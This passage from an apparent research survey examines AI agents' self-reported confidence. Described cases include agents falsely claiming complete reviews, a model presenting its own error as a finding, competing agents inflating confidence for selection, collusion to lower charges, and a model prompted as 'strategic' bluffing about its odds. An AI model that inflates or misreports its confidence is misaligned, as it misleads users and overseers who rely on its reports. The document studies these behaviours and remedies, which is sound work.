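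The agents had trouble telling good patches from bad ones even after seeing them. They gave a randomly chosen successful patch a higher estimated probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their estimates before writing any code were slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though with 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. For one patch that failed, the estimate rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after it.

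Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points but roughly doubled the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that the search for bugs found some real information.

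GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but a preference for their own work does not explain these results, because Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own and the reviewers were overconfident in every combination. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers another explanation, based on tests of a coding agent in business software. The agent got an error message whenever its code was faulty, but no warning when the code ran and carried out the wrong business decision. It almost always reported success. Training on programming tasks, where code that runs and passes its tests counts as a success, may teach agents to equate the two.

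Newer agents still give unreliable accounts of their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* asked twelve agents to review files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap, and the rate was at least 59% for every model. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. The test makes no assumption about intent, so it cannot separate honest error from inflation. But a false claim about which files an agent opened is harder to excuse as a misjudgement than a poor forecast is, because the agent's own record shows what it opened.

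The research group Epoch AI has tried recent models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The pilot experiment shows that a strong model can still present its own error as a finding, but a single case cannot show whether calibration has improved since MarketBench.

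Fradkin and Krishnan argue that developers should train models to assess themselves, as a skill separate from doing the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets out a training target for this. At every step, the agent states a probability that the whole task will succeed, and the final result serves as the label. This avoids having to decide whether each step was correct, which is often unclear when a task has many valid solutions. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead fits a simple statistical model that predicts success from the agent's internal activity as it chooses its actions, rather than from its stated confidence, and tests the predictions on coding tasks not used to fit the model.

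## Agents that compete for a coordinator's attention

The models in MarketBench stated their chances of success without knowing that their answers would affect whether they got work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, told models this and measured how their answers changed. (They are not the team that built the Agora auction.) In each of the main experiment's 200 web searches, six agents collect documents and each report the probability that their contribution is relevant. A coordinator takes up to three documents from each of the two agents with the highest reports, merges them and keeps five. Two agents run on Qwen3-4B and two on Qwen3-8B, both small open models, and two on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six finish collecting before they report, so a higher number cannot reflect better work.

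Agents that share a goal also report their confidence to each other. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), agents handle successive parts of one task, and each sends the next its answer and the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The next agent acts on that number automatically, so a bad estimate can mislead every later step. But no agent wins a place by exaggerating, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where six agents compete for two places and can get one only with a high report.

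### Small overstatements near the cutoff

An obvious remedy is to pay each agent a proper score, which is highest on average when the agent states what it believes. Zhou and colleagues use 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the documents turn out to be relevant and 0 if they do not. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so that higher is better. An agent that overstates its belief by d loses d² on average, or ηd² if the coordinator multiplies the score by a weight η. If a place is worth b to the agent, an overstatement that wins the place pays whenever

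b > ηd².

If a place is worth 0.1 and the weight is 1, an agent gains from overstating its score by any amount below about 0.32, as long as that lifts it past the cutoff.

Small overstatements barely lower the score. Halving an overstatement cuts the penalty to a quarter, while the value of the place stays the same. A heavier weight therefore narrows the range of overstatements that benefit an agent but never eliminates it. The coordinator needs a weight of at least 10 to deter an agent 10 points below the cutoff, and at least 1,000 to deter an agent 1 point below.

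An agent that crosses the cutoff from just below does little harm, because it is almost as good as the agent it displaces. Most of the damage comes from agents that start far below. With a benefit of 0.1 and a weight of 1, an agent can gain by displacing a rival whose documents are 30 percentage points more likely to be relevant.

Hiding the cutoff doesn't remove the motive to overstate. If an agent thinks the cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every increase in its report slightly improves its chance of a place, and its expected payoff is highest when it overstates by b/(2η). With the weight η at 1, that is 5 percentage points if b is 0.1 and 50 if b is 1. In the second case, every agent that believes it has at least an even chance reports 100%, and the coordinator can no longer rank them.

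### The same models under different payoffs

Each model first judged its own documents and stated a confidence. Zhou and colleagues kept the documents, the evidence and this answer fixed, then asked the same model for its confidence again under different payoffs. A neutral condition offered no reward, a second rewarded selection alone, and a third rewarded selection together with the Brier-type score. Because only the payoffs differed, the experiment could separate inflated confidence from honest error.

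| Payoff | Average change relative to the neutral answer | Average distance from the original answer | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection plus Brier-type score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

When only selection counted, almost all the agents whose original answer was too low to win a place raised it enough to win one. The score cut the average rise by about two-thirds, but half of these agents still raised their answer enough to win a place.

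Even without a reward, asking the models again moved their stated confidence up or down by 0.185 on average, which probably accounts for much of the 0.225 in the last row. No eligible agent crossed the cutoff in the neutral condition, which is odd given how much the answers moved. Zhou and colleagues may have set the cutoff from the neutral answers, which would guarantee that result. The average changes of 0.218 and 0.070 do not depend on the cutoff and are well outside the margin of error.

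In these experiments a place was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1. An agent's report can exceed its belief by at most 1, so the penalty for overstating is never larger than the value of a place, and an agent gains from practically every overstatement that lifts it over the cutoff. The 48% of eligible agents that stayed below the cutoff therefore missed a gain. Some of them may have raised their reports but not far enough, since they could not see their rivals' reports.

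Zhou and colleagues then gave the models a tool that calculates the expected payoff of every report they could submit. The tool does not identify the best report, so the model still has to choose. With this tool, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed under the same combination of selection reward and Brier-type score.

The rise from 51.6% to 75.3% fits the idea that better optimisers exaggerate more, but it is weak evidence. Models with the tool also saw their rivals' reports, so they knew how high to go. Seeing a table of payoffs may also lead a model to think it should care about them. Zhou and colleagues did not compare stronger models with weaker ones in this test. The arithmetic is a better reason to expect more capable agents to cross more often. An agent that calculates correctly and cares only about its payoff will cross whenever it can, because at these values crossing always increases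 its payoff. When the researchers replaced the models' choices with a program that picks the report with the highest payoff, the coordinator never selected what it would have selected from the original answers.

### Better calibration and worse choices

A coordinator can select worse documents even when agents' confidence becomes more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested collaborative calibration, in which agents deliberate together and revise their confidence. It improved the average Brier score, the usual measure of such accuracy, from 0.414 to 0.198. But the quality of the documents the coordinator selected fell from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list.

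Suppose three agents' documents have a 40%, 20% and 10% chance of being relevant, but the agents state 95%, 90% and 85%. Their average Brier score is a poor 0.615, yet the coordinator still picks the best agent. If the agents discuss their estimates and all settle on 25%, the Brier score improves to 0.18, but the coordinator has to pick at random, and its chance of getting relevant documents drops from 40% to 23%. The coordinator needs differences between the agents' scores to choose well, and a shared correction can erase them.

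The selection reward then lowered the quality of the selected documents further, from 0.364 to 0.301, when a program started from the revised beliefs and chose the highest-reward report for each agent. The coordinator made the same selection as it would have made from honest reports in only 2.5% of searches.

The three models also differed greatly in how well they judged their own documents. DeepSeek's original answers had a Brier score of 0.138, against 0.575 for Qwen3-8B and 0.528 for Qwen3-4B. Both Qwen models did much worse than an agent that always stated 50%, which would score 0.25. Yet when the program chose the reports that earned the most reward under the Brier-type score, it moved DeepSeek's furthest from its beliefs, by 0.668 on average compared with about 0.2 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this does not make DeepSeek more strategic, because the size of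 the shift also depends on the distance from the cutoff. DeepSeek's estimates were probably lower and more realistic, which left it far below its overconfident rivals. A well-calibrated agent can therefore have a reason to inflate its scores when other agents honestly overestimate theirs.

### Paying for forecasts that change a decision

Economists and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on what would happen under each of a decision maker's options. The decision maker then takes the option with the best forecast. Only that option produces a result, so the market cancels bets on the others.

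Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward a false forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between investing in solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays her according to how much she improves the forecast for the option the company chooses.

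If she is honest, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because the wind forecast needs no correction. If she reports the truth about solar but claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar. She then earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company gets the worse investment. Her only motive is the scoring, which pays only for forecasts that the company tests. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states more generally that when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule guarantees honest reports.

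Chen and colleagues solve this by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing the score by the probability of the option chosen. The company might choose wind 95% of the time and solar 5% of the time. A solar forecast is then scored only one time in twenty, but its score is multiplied by twenty. On average the expert earns what she would if the company tested both options, however her forecasts influence its choice, so she gains nothing by lying about wind.

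They compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question it will be, they neglect the rest. If the assistant instead picks at random from all the questions, and scales up the marks for the less likely ones, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

To keep the experts honest in this way, the company must sometimes make an investment it believes is wrong. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market cannot avoid this, because every option needs a chance above zero of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception under certain conditions. If all the experts report at once without seeing each other's forecasts, none of them knows which option will win, and this uncertainty can replace the random choice.

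Unlike the solar expert, who cared only about her score, an agent competing for a place also cares about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses this case. In its example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

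Boutilier's remedy is for the mayor to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gained from her decision. The deduction cancels his gain, so only the score can influence him. Boutilier also proved that every payment rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy for an expert with a stake in the decision has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide, as long as he can check afterwards which decision she took.

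The mayor does have to know the size of the kickback. Boutilier showed that if she knows it only to within some margin δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if she treats the uncertainty consistently, for instance by always assuming the lowest possible figure. With a Brier-type score of weight 1, a possible gain of 0.01 can make it worthwhile to overstate a probability by up to 10 percentage points. The overstatement can change the decision only if the forecaster's belief is close to the point at which the mayor is indifferent between the park and the hall, so the mayor's loss is limited too. Boutilier therefore suggests making the score steepest around such points and flatter elsewhere.

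*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers a firm that asks an expert for a recommendation and a forecast, and always follows the recommendation. Paying the expert a Brier-type score for the forecast can reward bad recommendations. If one project has an even chance of success and another is certain to fail, the expert gets a higher score by recommending the one that will fail, because its result is easy to predict.

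They show that the firm can instead give or sell the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the project to do well, and so recommends the best one. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, and the number bought reveals the project's expected value. This method can't reward the expert for accuracy about anything else, such as the project's risk. With several experts, the firm must also prevent anyone from betting against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

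### Three agents and one place

Zhou and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. An example shows what each part adds. Agents A, B and C compete for one place, and believe their documents have a 60%, 70% and 40% chance of being relevant. The coordinator values a relevant document at 1, being selected is worth 0.1 to any agent, and the score has a weight of 1. B and C are honest, and A is considering whether to report 71% and take B's place.

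If A reports honestly, it isn't selected, and its expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.76. Reporting 71% lowers the expected score to about 0.748 but gets A selected, which adds 0.1 and brings the total to about 0.848, so A does better by overstating.

The simplest repair, proposed by Boutilier, is for the coordinator to subtract 0.1 from the payment of whichever agent it selects. A's total for reporting 71% then falls to 0.748, below the 0.76 it gets for reporting honestly. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring.

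It removes the motive to overstate, but only by a small margin. A loses just 0.012 by taking a place that should have gone to B, so a small mistake in calculating its payoff could lead it to do so anyway. The full mechanism increases this loss by charging the selected agent for what it displaces. If A takes the place, it pays 0.70, the value the coordinator could have expected from the best of the other agents according to their reports. It receives 1 if its own documents prove relevant, which it expects to happen 60% of the time. Together, the charge and the credit leave A 0.10 worse off on average.

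| A reports | Score and benefit of selection | Benefit cancelled | Benefit cancelled, with charge and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 71% | 0.848 | 0.748 | 0.648 |

Economists call the charge a Clarke pivot payment, after Edward Clarke, who described it in 1971. It resembles the price in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. B, which should get the place, pays 0.60 for displacing A, and its expected credit is 0.70, so it gains 0.10 by being selected. C pays nothing because it displaces no other agent. The credit works like a share in the agent's own project, since it is worth most to the agent that is most likely to succeed.

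The charge and the credit would give the place to the right agent even without a score. But A could then report any number below 70% without penalty, so the coordinator would learn little about A's quality from its report. In one of Zhou and colleagues' test cases, an agent that believed 16.5% could report anything from 1% to 36% and do equally well. With the proper score, an agent does best only by reporting its actual belief.

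The last part is the audit. Both the credit and the score depend on whether the documents were relevant, and checking all of them is expensive. The coordinator therefore checks each agent's documents with some probability ε, and divides the payments that depend on the result by ε. Auditing 30% of the time, as in most of the experiments, means multiplying these payments by 3.33 when an audit takes place and paying nothing otherwise. The average stays the same, just as it does for the teaching assistant's students. The complete payment to an agent is

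−(benefit of selection) − (charge for displacement) + (z/ε) × [xy + η(1 − (r − y)²)],

where z is 1 if the coordinator audits the agent and 0 if it does not, and x is the value of the agent's place, or 0 if it has none.

The audit has to be a fresh random draw made after the reports are in, and an agent's chance of being audited must not depend on what it reported. The draw must also include agents that the coordinator did not select, because otherwise an agent could avoid audits by reporting a number too low to win. Chen and colleagues make the decision itself random, whereas here the coordinator always selects the agents with the highest reports and only the audit is random.

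An auditor can inspect the documents the coordinator didn't use because all six agents have already collected theirs. Coding agents that bid for a job can't be audited this way, since the losing bidders have done no work. To audit one, the allocator would have to pay it to do the job as well, or sometimes give it the job at random, as in Chen and colleagues' scheme.

### How the remedies performed

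Zhou and colleagues tested both remedies on models with the payoff tool.

| Payment rule | Average distance from the original answer | Eligible agents that crossed | Same selection as from the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-type score, benefit not cancelled | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

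Cancelling the benefit almost eliminated the exaggeration. The simpler rule reproduced the selection based on the original answers more often than the full mechanism did. The models also picked the report with the highest payoff more often under the simpler rule (93.7% against 86.7%). The full mechanism had fewer crossings, but both rates are so low that the difference may mean little.

This was an easy test of honesty. Each model saw its original confidence and a table of payoffs in which reporting that same number earned the most. It could answer correctly by finding the largest entry or by repeating its original confidence. The experiment without the tool did not include either remedy, so it is unclear whether models would report honestly if they had to work out from a description that honesty earns the most. Boutilier's forecaster can work this out unaided, but under the full mechanism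 a model must reason about displaced rivals, random audits and several payments at once.

To measure the effect of inflated reports, Zhou and colleagues had a program choose the report that would earn each agent the highest reward. The selected documents had a quality of 0.274 when agents were rewarded only for being selected, 0.328 with the Brier-type score and 0.452 with the full mechanism, almost the same as the 0.453 from the original answers. They repeated the test with six specialist agents diagnosing 50 database faults, where the coordinator could pass on only two diagnoses. The success rate of those two was 50.0% with the selection reward alone, 62.7% with the Brier-type score and 90.7% with the full mechanism.

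With perfect calculation, compensated proper scoring does as well as the full mechanism, as Boutilier's theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues accept this and claim an advantage only when agents calculate imperfectly. They tested this claim by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the payoffs given to the program. Because the score is flat around the truth, an error of 0.05 can make a report that is 22 points off look as good as an honest one. Under compensated proper scoring, the agents' reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases, and the quality of the selected documents was 0.299. Under the full mechanism, the figures were 11.2% and 0.356. Both quality figures are far below 0.453, and 0.299 is worse than the perfectly calculating program achieved without compensation.

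Giving the score more weight could replace the displacement charge. When Zhou and colleagues raised the weight in compensated proper scoring from 1 to 8, its performance rose to roughly that of the full mechanism. But the increase also makes the payments for accuracy eight times as large, and the part of their variance that comes from auditing 64 times as large.

### Misjudged benefits, rare audits and collusion

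Both remedies require the coordinator to know how much an agent benefits from being selected. Zhou and colleagues varied the true benefit while the coordinator kept subtracting the same amount. When that amount was off by 5%, perfectly calculating agents produced the same selection as honest ones in only about 15% of cases under compensated proper scoring and 46.5% under the full mechanism. With no error, both figures were 100%.

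If an agent gains 1 from being selected and the coordinator subtracts 5% too little to cancel that benefit, the agent keeps 0.05. Under compensated proper scoring, the agent then gains from overstating its confidence if the square of the overstatement is less than 0.05, so agents up to 22 points below the cutoff have a reason to overstate enough to cross it. In a contest for one place worth 1, the displacement charge adds a penalty roughly equal to the overstatement, and only agents within about 5 points of the cutoff still gain. If the coordinator subtracts too much, agents just above the cutoff understate their confidence to avoid selection.

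The fall to 15% is less serious than it sounds, because an exact match requires the same two agents in the same order. Swapping two agents of almost equal quality counts as a failure, although it does the coordinator little harm. Still, a 5% margin is very hard to meet. A platform can meet it if the platform itself hands out the benefit, such as a quota of future queries. It is very unlikely to do so if selected agents also gain customers or a reputation elsewhere, and Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee.

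Rare audits preserve the average payment but make each payment a gamble. If the coordinator always audits, honest agent A in the example receives 0.84 when its documents are relevant and 0.64 when they are not. If it audits one time in ten, A receives nothing nine times out of ten and 8.4 or 6.4 the rest of the time. Where F is the part of the payment that depends on the result, the variance is

E[F²]/ε − (E[F])²,

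which grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε when audits are rare. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, auditing one case in ten multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 for the web searches and by 30.1 for the database faults. In more than half of the searches, the coordinator audited nobody. With six agents and a 10% chance for each, the expected share is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

Part of this variance is avoidable. The score of 1 − (r − y)² includes a constant 1 that doesn't depend on the result. The coordinator could award that 1 whether or not it audits, and scale up only the squared-error term. For agent A, with one audit in ten, this would cut the variance from about 5.3 to 0.6 without changing its incentives.

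The displacement charge also gives agents a reason to collude. B pays 0.60 for its place because A reported 60%. If A lowers its report to C's 40%, B pays 0.40 and saves 0.20. A's expected score drops by only 0.04, so the two can share a gain of 0.16 at the coordinator's expense. Agents that belong to one operator would not need to agree on how to share it. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion to future work, along with agents that change their documents to look better to an auditor.

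The question of who pays the agents also remains open. In the three-agent example, the honest agents together receive an expected 2.31 from the coordinator for documents with an expected value of only 0.70. Giving the score less weight would reduce this payment, but it would also reduce the penalty for mistakes. The coordinator could drop the fixed payment of 1, but every honest agent would then lose money on average and have no reason to take part. Boutilier found a similar limit. An expert with a strong interest in the decision may prefer to give no forecast and hope for a good outcome, unless the decision maker pays enough to make up for what the expert loses by being honest.

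### What a payment means to a language model

The guarantee of honesty holds for an agent that maximises its expected payment in the current round and is indifferent to risk. The language models in the experiments had no use for money, and received the payoffs as descriptions in a prompt and, with the tool, as a table of numbers. Such descriptions clearly affect what models report, since just mentioning a selection reward raised their confidence by 22 points.

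A model may respond this way because it pursues the payoff, or because it treats the payoff as an instruction about what the user wants. In the second case, simply asking for an honest probability might work as well as charges and audits. Zhou and colleagues report no condition that combines a selection reward with such a request. The charges and audits would be worth using if models kept exaggerating despite the request.

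Payments have a more direct effect on an agent that learns from them, because training favours whatever reports have earned more, whether or not the agent understands the payment rule. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. The agents bet in a decision market and learned from the scores they earned. Rare audits would slow this kind of learning, because they make payments usually zero and occasionally very large. A learning agent isn't risk-averse, but it needs many more rounds to detect a small reward for honesty when payments vary that much.

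Real money can influence the company or person that operates the agent. An operator who earns more when the coordinator selects its agent can rewrite the agent's prompt or switch to a more confident model. Charges and deductions on the operator's account would discourage this. Operators fit the theory's assumption about motives better than language models do, but a coordinator has more difficulty estimating how much they benefit from being selected. Operators also have a reason to understate that benefit, because the coordinator subtracts only the benefit it knows about.

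## An assistant that reports its confidence to a user

The coordinator in the previous section could pay agents for accurate reports, but most people who use an AI assistant can't. A programmer asks a coding assistant whether it can build a feature, reads that it probably can, and either hands over the job or does it herself. If the assistant's provider earns a fee for every job she hands over, the main restraint on exaggeration is the risk that she will stop trusting the assistant.

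Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. The sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still convey information, but only coarsely when the two sides want different things. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to act on exactly that number, and the adviser wants her to act as if it were 0.12 higher. If she believed precise figures, the adviser would add 0.12 to each one. The most the adviser can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.26, and she then acts on the middle of that range, 0.63 or 0.13. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 would like her to choose 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The adviser can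 credibly give more detail when the gap between what the two sides want is smaller, and can convey nothing when the gap is 0.25 or more.

That model has only one message, so the sender cannot build a reputation. Sobel showed in 1985 that a sender who deals repeatedly with the same receiver may be more honest in order to build credibility. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti studied how far this incentive restrains an AI agent that reports its own chance of success.

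### A fee for every delegated task

In the model, a user faces two tasks, one after the other. She can do each task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an agent a smaller fee to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Before she decides, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports either a high or a low chance of success. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns the most in fees over the two rounds. Agents differ in ability, with more capable agents finding more tasks easy. The user does not know which kind of agent she has, and she sees a result only if she delegates.

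Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort she values at 4, and the agent's fee is 1. Working alone leaves her with 6. Delegating leaves her with 10p − 1 on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she does better by delegating when p is above 70%. Suppose also that 60% of tasks are easy for the agent and 40% are hard, and that it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, all agents here have the same ability.

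If every report is honest, the user delegates the easy tasks and keeps the hard ones. She averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, a gain of 1.2 over working alone. If every report is high, the reports carry no information, and a delegated task succeeds 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. Delegating would then average 5.6, less than the 6 she gets working alone, so she stops delegating, even for the easy tasks on which both sides would have gained.

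If strategic agents always report high confidence and honest agents do so only on easy tasks, the user will still delegate after a high report as long as she believes there is at least a 25% chance that her agent is honest. High reports are then right often enough for her to act on them.

### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues proved that there is no equilibrium in which a strategic agent reports honestly in the first round to protect its reputation. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its behaviour given what the other does.

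Suppose the user believes that every agent tells the truth. An agent with a hard task can admit it and earn nothing, or report high confidence and collect the fee. If it bluffs, it will fail 70% of the time. But the user knows that even easy tasks fail one time in ten, so she attributes the failure to bad luck and the agent loses no trust. An honest low report can even hurt the agent, because finding a task hard is a sign of low ability. In the last round, the agent bluffs simply because it has no future reputation to protect.

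The proof assumes that the two sides do not settle on an outcome in the last round that is worse for both of them. Without this assumption, honest reporting can still occur in the first round, but only when the agent would earn exactly the same from either report.

A more serious limit is that the user sees at most one result before her final decision. In the example, an agent that always reported high would succeed at about 13 of 20 delegated tasks, while an honest agent would succeed at 18 of 20 if she delegated only when it reported high. A user who kept a record would probably notice the difference. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for the rest of a longer relationship, since the agent always weighs a fee now against later trust. That describes the agent's motive reasonably well, but it leaves out the evidence a user would gather over many tasks.

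### A better reputation can permit more bluffing

Strategic agents in the model inflate either fully, reporting every hard task as easy, or partially, doing so only sometimes. Which they choose depends on how one failure would affect their reputation and how much they value the second fee.

If the user starts out 70% sure that her agent is honest, and strategic agents always bluff, one failure lowers her belief to 29%. She needs only 25% to delegate again, so she will. A strategic agent therefore loses nothing by bluffing, and it inflates its reported confidence as far as it can, no matter how much weight it gives the future.

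If the user's belief starts at 50%, one failure lowers it to 15% and she stops delegating. By bluffing on a hard task, the agent gains a fee now but has a 70% chance of losing the next one. It still bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee more than 0.7 times as much as the next. A more patient agent would lose by always bluffing. But if it never bluffed, failures would look like bad luck again and bluffing would carry no penalty. So it bluffs just often enough that one failure lowers the user's belief to exactly 25%, where she is indifferent between delegating and not, and sometimes delegates again.

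| User's initial belief that the agent is honest | Share of hard tasks a patient strategic agent reports as easy |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% |

The more the user trusts the agent, the more readily she blames a failure on luck, and the more bluffs the agent can hide among its honest high reports. If an already patient agent becomes more patient, it bluffs as much as before, but the user forgives more failures because a smaller threat is enough to restrain the agent. She forgives 29% of failures if the next fee matters twice as much to the agent as the current one, and 64% if it matters four times as much.

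There are two exceptions to this pattern. When the user's belief starts only just above 25%, even a success is not enough to keep her trust, because a high report is a sign of a strategic agent. The agent then inflates fully only if the current fee matters more to it than the next one. The second exception can occur when agents differ in ability. Over part of the range of reputations, bluffing can then become rarer as reputation improves. In that range, a low report makes the agent look less able, and the user may not trust it afterwards unless she takes the admission as strong evidence of honesty.

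### When an agent hides an easy task

If a user does a task herself, she doesn't learn how well the agent would have done it, so an agent can avoid being judged by talking her out of delegating. Concern for reputation can do harm in such settings. In a 2003 model by the economists Ely and Välimäki, customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his wish to look good can lead them to stop hiring him.

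In the Confidence Game, an agent gains by reporting an easy task as hard only if a low-confidence report leaves the user at least as willing to delegate as a high-confidence one would. For that to happen, she must take low confidence as the better sign of an easy task. Honest agents report high confidence on all their easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user believes they outnumber the honest ones. Under-reporting therefore requires her belief in the agent's honesty to be below 50%. A strategic agent that under-reports always over-reports too, reporting every easy task as hard and some of its hard tasks as easy.

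This equilibrium is possible but not especially plausible, since the user and the agent would both have to expect the reversed meaning. The experiments could not test it because their model almost never under-reported.

### A model that knew its true odds

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, along with the user's beliefs about its honesty and ability and the weight on each of the two fees. The researchers varied these beliefs and weights over 100 combinations and collected 3,999 valid answers. The user in the game would delegate if she thought the chance of success was above 60%.

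The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%. It reported a low chance on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks. Honest misjudgement cannot explain the false reports, because the model had the correct figure. But the prompt also cast it as a "strategic" agent, explained that such an agent's signal need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its fees. The experiment therefore measured how the model behaves in a role that permits bluffing. An assistant without such instructions might bluff much less.

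The next table compares how often the model bluffs on hard tasks with the theory's prediction. With these payoffs, the theory's threshold between a patient and an impatient agent is a weight of 46% on the first fee.

| Weight on the first fee | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
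| A failure ends trust: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| A failure ends trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Too little trust to begin with: model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The close match in the fourth row is mostly a coincidence of averages. The theory's 57% is an average of lie rates that range from 14% to 93%, depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates varied only between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more when the first fee mattered more, but it did so even when its reputation was safe and the theory predicts no change.

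The model seems to have held back from bluffing because it underestimated the user's trust. The researchers asked it to state the payoff it expected from each report in each round. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When the second fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of it. It acted on these forecasts, choosing the report with the higher stated payoff 95% of the time when the two differed. A model that predicted the user better would probably bluff more. This agrees with the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which agents exaggerated more often once they had a tool for calculating payoffs.

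The rate of bluffing also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. The headline figure of 56% comes from the version that made the model work out its payoffs in both rounds and reminded it that its report would affect the second. A provider could raise or lower the rate with instructions that users never see.

### The same model on mathematics questions

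In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success, as it would in practice. Arghal and colleagues gave it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them several times. Each time it answered once in the ordinary way and once inside the game, with a confidence from 0 to 1.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
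| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The plain answers show honest miscalibration of about 10 points. The game doubled this gap. About a third of the increase came from inflated reports, and the rest came from a 6-point drop in accuracy. If accuracy had stayed the same, the gap would have grown to 13.2 points. The researchers could not establish why accuracy dropped. It still dropped when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer output or removed the instruction to reason.

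The loss of discrimination between right and wrong answers matters more to a user than a steady 10-point exaggeration, which the user could correct by subtracting 10 points. In the game, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, and 56% of the reports were exactly 1. When an agent gives most of its answers the same top score, no correction to the scores can separate the good answers from the bad ones within that group. On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or more in the game 65% of the time.

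### Lost information and exploitation

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much these reports harm the user by putting the bluffing rates from the first experiment into their model. They distinguish a naive user, who believes the reports, from a sophisticated one, who knows how often strategic agents bluff and decides accordingly.

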